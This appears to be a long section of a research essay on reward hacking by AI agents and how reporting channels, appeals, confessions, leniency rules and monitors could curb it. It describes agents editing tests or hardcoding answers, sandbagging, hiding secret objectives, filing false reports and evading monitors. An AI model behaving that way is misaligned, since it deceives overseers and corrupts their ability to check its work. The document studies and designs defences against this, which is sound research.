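In August 2026, Gomez tested whether agents would use such a channel. The agents worked on nine programming problems from EvilGenie whose tests rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Gomez selected eight models from five developers that reward-hacked in at least 8% of attempts without any intervention. Some agents received a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, some received a written rule against editing the tests or hardcoding answers, and others received both or neither. A further group received only a brief instruction in the prompt.

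| What the agent received | Attempts with reward hacking | Attempts with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No channel |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% | No channel |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Written rule | 9.7% | No channel |
| Channel and written rule | 5.3% | 26.4% |

Each figure covers 360 attempts. The written rule reduced reward hacking more than the channel did when Gomez tested them separately, and it also made agents use the channel more. Even the channel's effect may come partly from its instruction that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. The share of problems solved hardly changed, at 50.6% with neither measure and 52.5% with both, so agents weren't avoiding reward hacking by giving up.

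With both measures, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking. The 19 remaining cases all came from two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash reward-hacked more often with only the channel (28.9%) or only the rule (31.1%) than with neither. Most of the 19 cases involved editing a test file. Gomez counted any such edit as reward hacking, including in 70 attempts across the four main conditions where the agent's solution was correct. Some of those edits may have been attempts to repair a broken test. The three OpenAI models had no text-editing tool and made almost none of the edits, which makes them harder to compare with Google's.

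Of 154 reports, 153 identified the actual defect, and most of those also proposed a correction. A monitor that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments raised a concern in 797 attempts and identified the right defect in 86% of them. In the 720 attempts where agents had the reporting channel, the monitor found the defect in 275, and the reports identified it in another 73. Agents could always have mentioned a defect in their final answer, but they did so in only 213 of 1,800 attempts. That is far fewer than the 797 in which the monitor raised a concern, so agents often had the information and didn't disclose it.

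Only two of the 154 attempts with a report also involved reward hacking. That alone doesn't prove that reporting replaces exploits, because agents that tend to report problems may also be less inclined to cheat. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, though it covers only nine problems of one kind.

Gomez tested deployed agents whose weights did not change, so the experiment can't show what would happen if training rewarded the reports or kept rewarding the exploits. Training can reinforce a report only if some attempt produces one. If agents report a defect in 16.4% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no report about 24% of the time. At 26.4%, this falls to about 9%. The experiment therefore suggests that putting a written rule in the training prompt could help get reporting started by giving training more reports to reinforce.

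### Appeals with a stated probability

The speculative proposal for a hierarchy of judges, described earlier, would build such a channel into training by letting the agent suspend its work at any point and appeal. An appeal must contain a claim that someone else can check, such as proof that a necessary file is missing, or, if the instructions are ambiguous, the narrowest question that would resolve the ambiguity. A separate verifier decides appeals and sends difficult ones up the hierarchy. The attempt starts again if an appeal succeeds because the task was impossible, and the original reward stands if the appeal fails.

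The agent also has to give the probability that its appeal will succeed, and it receives a separate reward for this part of its output based on the Brier score. Suppose an appeal really has a 30% chance. If the agent gives a probability of p, its average loss is

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.3)².

| Probability the agent gives | Loss if the appeal succeeds | Loss if it fails | Average loss |
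|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The loss is smallest at 30%, so the agent gains nothing by overstating or understating the appeal. This is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

That guarantee holds only if nothing else depends on the stated probability, but the proposal would also use it to allocate scarce reviewing time. Suppose the verifier reads only appeals with a stated probability of at least 50%, a successful appeal is worth 1 to the agent, and unread appeals are neither scored nor granted. An agent with a 30% chance of success gets nothing if it states 30%. If it states 50%, it gains 0.3 on average and loses 0.25 through the Brier loss, so it does better by exaggerating. The designer could prevent this by doubling the weight of the Brier loss.

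The scoring rule has another weakness, which is that an agent that never appeals never loses anything. The proposal would counter this in two ways:

- The training program interrupts some attempts at random and makes the agent give a probability that an appeal would succeed. If the agent gives a high probability but hadn't appealed, it receives a penalty.
- The designer plants tasks that are known to be impossible, for example by removing a file, and penalizes agents that don't appeal.

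The policy might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those, so the random interruptions have to continue throughout training. The policy also learns nothing from a planted task when no attempt in the group includes an appeal, because the advantages are then all zero.

Some claims, such as that a software flaw can't be exploited, are much harder to check than a claim that a file is missing. If the verifier can't decide whether a claim is true, the designer can leave the attempt out of training. The verifier must also check that the evidence is genuine, since an agent can fabricate it. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt (2026) in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

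### Will agents call every hard task broken?

OpenAI plans to reward its agents for stopping safely, correctly identifying broken tasks and asking for clarification. It adopted this plan after finding that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. One objection is that a model rewarded for stopping will call any hard task broken.

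Research on abstention, meaning an agent's decision to stop, suggests that current models stop too rarely and too late. Luo, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Agentic abstention*, gave 13 models tasks that they couldn't resolve. According to Gomez's summary, most models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have, and they seldom stopped as soon as the evidence justified it. In Gomez's own experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed reports in 53.3% of its attempts when it had the channel and the rule. It wasn't using reports as an excuse to quit, since it solved about as many problems as before and its attempts with reports ran longer than those without.

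But neither study rewarded models for stopping, and a reward could change this quickly. Suppose a task has a probability q of being broken, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability h if it isn't. Continuing then earns (1 − q)h on average. If a report ends the attempt and earns 1 when correct and −c when wrong, it earns q − (1 − q)c. Reporting pays better when

q / (1 − q) > h + c.

| Honest success rate on sound tasks | Chance of a defect at which reporting pays, with no penalty for false reports | With a penalty of 1 |
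|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29% | 58% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |

The objection therefore holds for a reward with no penalty for false reports. On the harder task, training would favour reporting the task as broken even if it were 95% likely to be sound. The calculation also holds only if the designer checks every report. An unchecked reward of 0.1 for stopping would exceed the expected reward for honest work on every task with a 5% success rate.

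A penalty for false reports largely solves this, but it also discourages reports from an agent that has a reasonable suspicion but no proof. A gentler measure is to let the agent keep working after it files a report, as Gomez's agents could. The agent then doesn't give up its chance of success by reporting, so h no longer affects the comparison and the agent has no more incentive to report a hard task than an easy one. Some penalty is still necessary, because otherwise the agent would gain by reporting every task.

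Even at a low rate, false reports could outnumber true ones. Suppose 5% of 10,000 attempts are on broken tasks, and agents report 26.4% of those, as in Gomez's experiment. That gives 132 true reports. If agents also report 2% of the 9,500 attempts on sound tasks, the designer receives 190 false reports, and only 41% of all reports are correct. Gomez's accuracy figure of 99.4% doesn't rule this out, because Gomez gave agents the reporting channel on the defective problems but not on the sound ones.

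A designer could measure how often agents falsely report defects by giving them hard tasks with known solutions and carefully checked tests, where any reported defect would be false.

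## Leniency for agents that report their own exploits

An agent that has already used an exploit may lose its reward by reporting it, unlike an agent that reports a broken test it hasn't exploited. Competition authorities have a similar problem with cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. The members know what they did but have strong reason to keep quiet, so authorities offer leniency to those that confess.

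### Immunity for the first to confess

The United States introduced leniency for cartels in 1978 and made it much more attractive in 1993. The European Union followed in 1996. Under the current EU rules, set out in the European Commission's *Leniency*, the first company to report a cartel pays no fine if its information is enough to start an investigation. Companies that come forward later can get a reduction if their evidence adds significantly to the case: 30% to 50% for the first, 20% to 30% for the second, and up to 20% for any others.

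Suppose four members of a cartel each face a fine of €100 million. The first to report the cartel pays nothing, the second pays €50 million to €70 million, the third €70 million to €80 million, and the last at least €80 million. A few days' delay can therefore cost a company tens of millions of euros. According to an EU note published by the OECD, a company can reserve its place in the queue while it collects evidence. A company that coerced others into the cartel can get a reduction but not immunity.

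A company that receives leniency still owes its victims compensation. In the United States, a successful applicant escapes fines and criminal sentences, but customers who overpaid can sue it. They can normally claim three times their loss, but an applicant that meets certain conditions no longer has to pay the tripled amount, according to JD Supra.

### Does leniency reduce the number of cartels?

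Companies have used cartel leniency programmes. *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization* (Chang and Harrington, 2009) reports that the European Commission granted some leniency in 45 of the 50 cartel cases it decided between 1998 and 2007, which lowered the average fine per cartel from €199 million to €123 million. PYMNTS reports that companies with full immunity avoided about €10 billion in EU fines over 16 years.

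Heavy use of leniency doesn't prove that there are fewer cartels, because nobody can count the ones that remain secret. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested a model of cartel behaviour against 20 years of American cases and found results consistent with better detection and deterrence. But a study by Brenner, cited by Chang and Harrington, found no evidence that the EU's 1996 programme made collusion harder, though its data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision to the programme. Leniency generally leads to fewer cartels in the laboratory experiments that Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021) discuss in *The Leniency Rule Revisited*.

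Leniency could even increase the number of cartels. In Chang and Harrington's model, an authority with limited staff spends its time on companies that confess and pursues other cases less aggressively. Unstable cartels stop forming, but stable ones last longer because they are less likely to be investigated. The total number of cartels can therefore rise even when many companies apply for leniency. *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* also found that offering partial leniency can make collusion easier than offering none.

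Applications for leniency can also decline. JD Supra describes a fall over several years in the number of companies reporting to the US authorities, which revised their programme in 2022 partly in response. A company confesses only if it thinks the authority or another cartel member might otherwise expose it.

An agent working alone has no partner who might confess first, so its incentive to confess has to come from the chance that the designer will find the exploit anyway. Several agents that share an exploit could race to confess first, but rewarding them for accusing each other would also give them a reason to make false accusations.

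### What a confession should cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much leniency a lone offender should get. They start from Becker's model of crime. If an authority examines people with probability p and fines offenders s, an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay ps. The authority should charge someone who confesses

r = ps,

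or very slightly less. With a fine of $1,000 and a 20% chance of examination, a confession should cost $200. Someone who would gain $300 from the offence commits it with or without the option to confess, and someone who would gain $100 doesn't commit it in either case. Leniency therefore leaves deterrence exactly where it was.

Self-reporting leaves the authority with fewer people to examine. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 commit the offence. Examining 20% of everyone takes 2,000 examinations. If all the offenders confess, the authority needs only 1,800 to keep the same risk of examination for everyone else. The offenders also pay a sure $200 instead of facing a 20% chance of a $1,000 fine, which benefits those who dislike risk.

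Kaplow and Shavell point out that if the authority sometimes finds innocent people guilty, everyone it punishes after an examination will be innocent, because all the guilty will have already confessed. Leniency still saves more than it would if the authority made no such mistakes, because an error-prone authority has to examine more people to deter the same offences.

In practice, offenders often don't report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for confessing may be too small, that people may underestimate the risk of being caught, or that they may know their own offence would be hard to detect. Some don't realise they have broken a rule, such as a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated. Leniency also saves little when police watch a road, because they need the same number of officers whether or not some drivers confess to speeding. Similarly, a monitor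 that reads every attempt in training does the same work whether or not agents report their exploits. Leniency would mostly save on slower, more expensive audits.

### Leniency in the coding task

In the coding task, honest work earns 0.4 on average and the exploit always passes. Suppose the designer detects 20% of unreported exploits and gives each of those −1. An agent that uses the exploit and says nothing earns

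0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

on average. A confession therefore has to leave the agent with at least 0.6, or training will favour silence. But 0.6 is more than honest work earns, so training will also favour using the exploit and confessing.

A group of ten attempts might include five honest ones, of which two pass, and five that use the exploit and confess, earning 0.6 each. The average reward is 0.5, so each confessed exploit has an advantage of +0.1, while the honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.1. Training therefore makes the exploit more common, even though the agent reports it truthfully.

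Better detection creates room for a payment between the value of silence and the value of honest work.

| Chance of detecting an unreported exploit | Average reward for silence | Payments that favour confession over silence and honest work over both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | None |
| 20% | 0.6 | None |
| 30% | 0.4 | None |
| 40% | 0.2 | Between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | Between 0 and 0.4 |

Leniency can work only when the audit rate is above 30%, which is the rate Becker's condition already required for a penalty of 1. Leniency given through the same reward can't make up for weak enforcement, because any audit rate high enough for it to work would make the exploit unprofitable without it.

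The requirement is stricter still for an agent that can run the visible tests itself. It can try to solve the task honestly, see that the tests fail, and then decide whether to use the exploit. At that point honest work is worth 0 instead of 0.4, so any positive reward for a confessed exploit makes exploiting better than submitting the honest attempt. The designer would have to detect at least half of unreported exploits and give no reward for confessed ones.

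When detection is strong, leniency could still make training steadier, because each exploit the policy reports receives a fixed reward instead of one that depends on a random audit.

### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI avoids the problem by not paying for the confession out of the same reward. The method appears in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), and works like this:

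1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer.
2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
3. A separate judge scores the confession for honesty and completeness.
4. The confession's reward trains only the confession. It neither raises nor lowers the reward for the answer.

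Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding a model's confession to running an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained from the offence. No competition authority would offer such terms, because companies would fix prices to collect the reward for confessing. In training, these terms don't encourage the exploit, because the reward for the confession is never counted towards the answer.

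In the coding task, the exploit still earns an average reward of 0.6 and honest work 0.4, whatever the model confesses. But the reward for confessing no longer has to outweigh the 0.6, only the reward for a false denial.

Barak and colleagues expect an honest confession to earn more reward than a dishonest one because honesty is easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling its grader, so that trying to fool the grader earns more reward on average. Even if the model could fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession would earn more as long as the judge accepted it more than half the time. The model can usually show what it did, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for hidden ones.

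Confessions alone don't stop an exploit. If the grader rewards it, training keeps reinforcing it even if the model reports it accurately. The designer has to act on the confessions, for example by repairing the grader or choosing which tasks to audit. Deducting the exploit's reward after each confession would be riskier. Even if the deduction were used to train only the answer and not the confession, it would favour exploits that the model fails to recognise or report, much as penalising exploits that a monitor catches favours those it misses.

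### What the confession experiments found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, none of them from the confession training. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have hidden or missed about one violation in five.

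In one experiment, OpenAI knowingly used a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right. As training went on, the judge missed more violations of the word-count rule in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. Once a confession pointed out the wrong counts, even this judge could check them.

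This is good evidence that a flawed judge can still train honest confessions, at least when the violation is as easy to demonstrate as a miscounted sentence.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, where before it might have said it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the prompt warned that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit, so its confession would not give a reviewer the motive needed to apply a purpose requirement.

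### Objections to confessions

Models may learn to be honest only in the confession format. In the word-count experiment, the answer still misled its reader, while the confession was truthful. OpenAI would presumably reply that a confession is useful as long as it is honest, whatever the answer says. The judge needs no labels showing whether the model really misbehaved, so OpenAI can also train confessions across all its ordinary tasks. This makes the model less likely to confess only in safety tests.

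It's less clear that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and most of the tests gave the model no particular reason to lie in its confession. The improvement may come mainly from more thorough reports, which are valuable but don't show what a model would do if it had a strong reason to hide something.

Leniency also fails when the model is genuinely confused, which OpenAI found caused almost all the missed confessions. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. Like a firm that doesn't know its chemical is regulated, a confused model won't report, however lenient the terms. A policy that has learned to store test answers and treats this as normal programming may honestly confess to nothing. The fixed format adds to the problem, since a model may answer truthfully about every instruction on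 its list and omit a fault the list doesn't cover.

Subtle exploits may also be harder to confess convincingly than to hide. If a false denial fools the judge 99% of the time, but the judge accepts an honest explanation only 95% of the time because the exploit is complicated, the agent earns more by lying. Giving the judge more computing power would help, as would a larger reward for admitting the most serious fault.

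Designers also have to keep the task reward separate from the confession reward. Suppose they add the two together, and the judge accepts 95% of truthful confessions of an exploit but only 85% of truthful statements that the work was honest, because it is hard to prove that nothing went wrong. If each accepted report earns 1, the exploit gains another 0.1 over honest work on average. Barak and colleagues expect blatant misbehaviour to be the easiest to prove, so the combined reward would favour blatant exploits most. Rewarding only admissions of fault would be worse, since honest work would earn none of that reward. Separate rewards remove this incentive, but the same weights produce both the work and the report, so training one could still affect the other.

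Confessions may become more useful as models' written reasoning becomes less so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when told to. In the earlier experiments, confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer. But in many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons, a monitor reading confessions did worse than one reading the reasoning. Some of these comparisons tested whether a hint had influenced the model, which a confession of wrongdoing wouldn't necessarily cover.

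### Learning to admit small mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested self-reports from a model that had been instructed to lie. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective in its instructions, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret objective, but the fine-tuned model almost always admitted it. On F1, the measure used for TRACE, questioning scored 0 with the original model and 0.98 with the fine-tuned one. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

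Most of the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit errors they had written for it, without also training it to make those errors. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. On hard questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to call its answers false produced little honesty elsewhere, even though they were false. Training it to stand by those answers worked much better. A designer who wants honest reports may therefore have to train on faults that the policy itself commits and can recognise.

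As with OpenAI's confessions, the model pursued its secret objectives about as often as before. The training also lowered its compliance with system instructions from 72% to 61% when a user contradicted them. Some of the admissions may reflect this disobedience, because confessing meant breaking an instruction. The model could also read its objectives in the prompt, but an exploit learned through rewards may be a habit that it can't describe.

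Li and colleagues also left the original model unchanged and questioned the fine-tuned copy about the original's records. This worked less well but still far better than questioning the original. A designer could use such a copy to audit a policy without altering it.

### Paying for an exploit before anyone uses it

An untested proposal would reward agents for reporting that a task is hackable. The report must explain the exploit and prove it works, and it would earn slightly more than passing the task, say 1.1 instead of 1. In the coding task, using the exploit earns at most 1 and honest work averages 0.4, so training would favour the report.

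The earlier calculation does not apply here because the designer rewards the agent for reporting the exploit instead of using it. The report earns more than honest work, but on a task with a faulty grader, the designer prefers the report. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, still rewards the exploit but is meant to limit its side effects.

To prove the claim, the agent submits two nearly identical pieces of work that should both fail, only one of which contains the exploit. For the sorting task, these could be two functions that can't sort, one that stores the right answers and one that stores wrong ones. If the first passes and the second fails, the tests are rewarding the stored answers. Several model judges check the report, and a person confirms it before the designer repairs the task.

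If the judges reject the report, the agent gets the same task again without the option to report. It can then try to solve the task honestly. If it uses the exploit it described, it receives a severe penalty, and the designer learns that the report was right. The proposal also includes some tasks that the designer believes are secure, to catch false reports, and some with a planted flaw, to catch agents that exploit it without reporting it.

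Rewarding reports of exploits makes searching for them worthwhile, so the policy may become better at finding them. That skill would help the designer during training, but a user who later wanted the model to cheat could use it too. Rewarding only reports of new flaws would limit the incentive, as a cartel authority gives full immunity only to the first company to report. In GRPO, though, the policy may find the same flaw in several attempts at one task in the same round. The designer would have to reward all of those reports, because rewarding only one would train the policy against others that were equally good.

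## Penalties that fall on legitimate new solutions

Anyone who penalizes exploits will sometimes penalize honest work by mistake. In law, people who are never accused may also give up useful, lawful conduct for fear of being penalized, which economists call over-deterrence. Penalties can also push a policy in training away from good work that looks suspicious, even though the policy can't worry about being accused.

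### Keeping too far from the line

Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) models how people behave when they don't know where a court will set the legal limit. Suppose a factory emits ten tonnes of smoke a year, and each tonne does $1,000 of damage. Cutting the tenth tonne would cost the factory $1,500, while emitting an eleventh would earn it $700, so ten tonnes is the best level overall. The law requires "reasonable" emissions. The factory thinks a court might set the limit anywhere between eight and twelve tonnes, with equal probability, and a factory above the limit has to pay for all its damage.

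The court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, but the two errors don't cancel out. At ten tonnes, the factory has a 50% chance of paying $10,000, or $5,000 on average. At nine tonnes, it has a 25% chance of paying $9,000, or $2,250 on average. Cutting the tenth tonne therefore saves it $2,750 on average, so it will spend the $1,500 to cut it even though its neighbours gain only $1,000.

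In general, if F(x) is the probability of being held liable at level x and L(x) is the damage, the expected payment rises with x at the rate

F(x)L′(x) + F′(x)L(x).

The ideal rate is L′(x), the extra damage. The first term is smaller than L′(x) because the offender may escape liability, so it encourages too little care. The second term encourages too much care because taking more care also reduces the chance of having to pay at all.

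Calfee and Craswell found that over-deterrence disappears if offenders pay only for the damage above the limit. But the factory would then emit the eleventh tonne, because doing so would add only $625 to its expected payment. A fixed fine of $4,000 would give the right incentive, because each tonne raises the chance of liability by 25 percentage points and so adds $1,000 to the expected fine. The usual advice to divide the damage by the chance of punishment would give a fine of $20,000.

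A penalty in a training reward is usually a fixed deduction. If unusual code is more likely to be flagged, a heavy penalty gives ordinary code a higher expected reward, even where the unusual code is more useful. This is a drawback of using heavier penalties to make up for rare audits. Removing only the reward gained from a suspicious feature would penalize useful unusual code less, but it would also be less effective against exploits.

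### How broad anti-avoidance law should be

In *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Laws*, Weisbach treats the breadth of such laws as one of several choices that determine the cost of raising revenue. A broader law leaves people fewer ways to escape a tax, so they waste less effort rearranging their affairs. But it is also harder to administer and can discourage useful transactions. A government should broaden the law until raising another dollar this way costs society as much as raising it by other means, such as a higher tax rate. By the same reasoning, a designer should stop broadening a catch-all clause once better tests would prevent the next exploit while discouraging fewer good solutions.

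Anti-avoidance rules can reduce real investment in the countries that introduce them. De Mooij and Liu (2018), in *At a Cost*, studied companies in 27 countries that introduced or already had transfer pricing rules, which limit how groups shift profits through the prices their own companies charge each other. After a country introduced such rules, multinationals' affiliates there reduced investment by more than 11%. Total investment by these groups didn't fall significantly, so they probably moved much of the lost investment to other countries. The drop doesn't cleanly measure over-deterrence, because closing a route for avoidance raises the tax on an investment even if nobody is wrongly accused.

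Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, argues that an uncertain threshold can raise welfare because it changes deterrence in both directions and makes firms below the threshold more likely to be convicted. This could discourage barely worthwhile conduct while letting more valuable conduct continue. In training, though, a new method may look barely worthwhile until the policy has practised it.

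### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of 10,000 attempts are exploits. A monitor with 80% recall flags 80 of the 100 exploits. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 legitimate attempts. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct.

| Share of attempts that are exploits | Exploits flagged | Legitimate attempts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
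| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. When exploits are rare, most of its flags are false alarms, but that is also when a designer has the best chance of stopping an exploit before it spreads.

The effect of penalizing the other 86% depends on what those attempts have in common. If the false alarms are random, they mostly slow training. If they fall on programs with caches, the policy learns to avoid caches. At worst, it learns to submit almost nothing, as in the collapsed runs described earlier.

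At a 1% exploit rate, the designer penalizes about six legitimate attempts for each exploit caught. This is worthwhile only if missing an exploit does more than six times as much harm as wrongly penalizing a legitimate attempt. It often does, because training reinforces a missed exploit, while most legitimate attempts resemble thousands of others that could replace them. Penalizing a legitimate attempt that resembles no others does more harm, because it is harder to replace.

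### Why new solutions suffer most

A monitor's average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for new solutions. Suppose 300 of 9,900 legitimate attempts use a new method that succeeds 80% of the time, while the rest use a familiar one that succeeds 40% of the time. If the monitor flagged all 300 attempts that used the new method and only 195 of the others, its average false-positive rate would still be 5%.

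If a flag sets the reward to 0, the new method earns less than the familiar one once the monitor flags it more than about half the time. If a flag sets the reward to −1, that threshold drops to about 24%. Above the threshold, training would favour the familiar method, even though it works half as often.

Exploits and discoveries can look very similar when judged only against the usual solution, because both reach the result in a way nobody planned, often with less work. TRACE, for example, treats getting the reward early in the reasoning as a sign of cheating, so it might also flag a legitimate shortcut. OpenAI acknowledges that finding shortcuts can be the desired behaviour. Giving the judge the intended solution helps it recognize cheating, as CAISI found, but could also make it more likely to flag any other solution.

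New solutions are also rare at first. If a method appears once in a thousand attempts and the grader penalizes it the first few times, the policy may stop producing it before anyone finds out it works. The model that Egashira and colleagues trained could switch formats when the grader rejected one, but if a grader rejects the best available method, the policy can only switch to a worse one.

### Valid solutions that graders rejected

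One case comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark that tests customer-service agents. An airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights, and the correct response under the benchmark was to refuse a customer who wanted one. Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading the customer's cabin and then changing the flight, since the policy allowed basic economy passengers to upgrade and passengers in higher cabins to change flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution legitimate, but adds that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

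A court might treat the two steps as one forbidden change. Whether that would be fair depends on the purpose of the airline's rule. If the airline wants passengers to pay more for flexibility, this customer would have done so by upgrading. If the agent had then moved the customer back to basic economy for a refund, the upgrade would look much more like avoidance. The model stopped using the upgrade when the policy included an explicit statement that its purpose was to prevent every route to a change.

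Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the original airline test that keeps only 26 of its 50 tasks. Among other faults, some of the removed tasks had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy.

Programming tests can reject correct solutions over details that the task never specified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. Of the 138 tasks in OpenAI's audit, 35.5% had tests that enforced details like this, and another 18.8% tested for features the description hadn't requested. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, so the rates are probably lower across all 500 tasks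 in the benchmark.

Such tests favour models that remember the original code over models that work out their own solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one task, it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter the tests required but the task didn't clearly specify.

Making a grader stricter about wrong answers can also make it reject more right ones. One reward model in the survey by Gupta and Joshi accepted only 2.0% of answers that researchers had corrupted to make them wrong, but it also rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

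Cheating detectors make similar mistakes. In *EvilGenie*, the GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged one honest solution because it mistook an adjustable parameter for a sign of a rough workaround. In six other attempts, Gemini solved the problem correctly and then deleted the test script, probably because it had learned to tidy up its own test files. A detector that treats every change to a test file as reward hacking would flag all six. Hidden tests also wrongly flagged programs as cheating when they were too slow or mishandled an unusual input, but each of these programs failed only one hidden test.

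### How much performance false alarms cost

Wong and colleagues still recommend high recall, even if it means more false alarms. Their evidence suggests that the average loss in performance can be small. In the medical task, their best setup with a probe reduced performance by 1.2 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, and their best setup with a model judge didn't reduce it. In the biography task, performance was about the same with the improved monitors as with the original ones.

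The simulated monitor with 90% accuracy also penalized 10% of correct programs at random. Policies trained with it performed at least as well as those trained with the real monitors.

This is good evidence that scattered false alarms do little harm, but much weaker evidence about new solutions. In the medical task, an answer counted as correct only if it was consistent with a doctor's reference answer, so a better treatment that the doctor hadn't considered could count as a failure even without a monitor. The programming tests would give credit for an unusual solution, but losing one that appeared once in a thousand attempts would hardly change the average.

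Wong and colleagues also caution that no intervention fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. The judge in the medical task seems close to an exception, since it reduced reward hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The loss of performance was clearer in programming. Policies trained against the ordinary judge performed only slightly better than the untrained model and far worse than one trained without the loophole. But most of those runs also ended in reward hacking, so false alarms can't explain the whole difference.

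Accepting bad work did more damage than rejecting good work in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, but it isn't settled whether this is true in general. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its programming results don't establish the general claim, partly because only one model was trained with each model-based verifier.

### Advance rulings

Taxpayers who are unsure about a planned transaction can often ask the tax authority for a ruling before going ahead. In the United States, a private letter ruling generally binds the IRS if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. But the IRS said in Notice 2010-62 that it would not issue these rulings on whether a transaction meets the economic substance test, so taxpayers can't get this protection where the law is especially vague.

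Before writing the function, an agent could similarly ask whether it may call the built-in sort. The answer would apply to every attempt at that task, and the designer could add it to the task description. As in tax, approval should cover only what the agent described. If the agent gets permission to store results for speed and then stores the test answers, the permission shouldn't protect it from a penalty.

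This works best when the agent knows its plan is questionable. It would not have helped with the adjustable parameter, because few programmers would think to ask about it.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour describes conduct that will be accepted under the law. For example, an investor who waits long enough before buying back the same shares doesn't have to argue about whether the sale was a wash sale. The designer of a grader could likewise list built-in functions, adjustable parameters and caches as acceptable.

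An exploit may be designed to fit the list. The scheme in the delivery task used a cache, so a promise to accept every cache would protect it. The designer can add a condition that tests the substance, such as accepting a cache only if the program still gives the right answers after the cache is emptied. This condition would exclude the scheme and still allow the legitimate program.

### The burden of proof

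The Canadian and British anti-avoidance rules described earlier both give taxpayers the benefit of the doubt. Calfee and Craswell note that the burden of proof helps determine how likely a person is to be punished at each level of conduct. A heavier burden on the authority reduces over-deterrence but lets more offenders escape.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a demanding standard of proof. It counts a program as a confirmed exploit only if all of these are true:

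- A detector finds a known method of manipulating the tests in the code.
- The program passes the vulnerable version of the tests.
- It fails a stricter version that blocks those methods.

Confirming an exploit requires both suspicious code and failure on the stricter tests. The suspicious code may never run, or the program may be correct without it, and a program may fail the stricter tests for an unrelated reason. This standard protects unfamiliar solutions well, but it can't confirm an exploit that uses an unknown method, and it clears correct programs that contain an unnecessary exploit.

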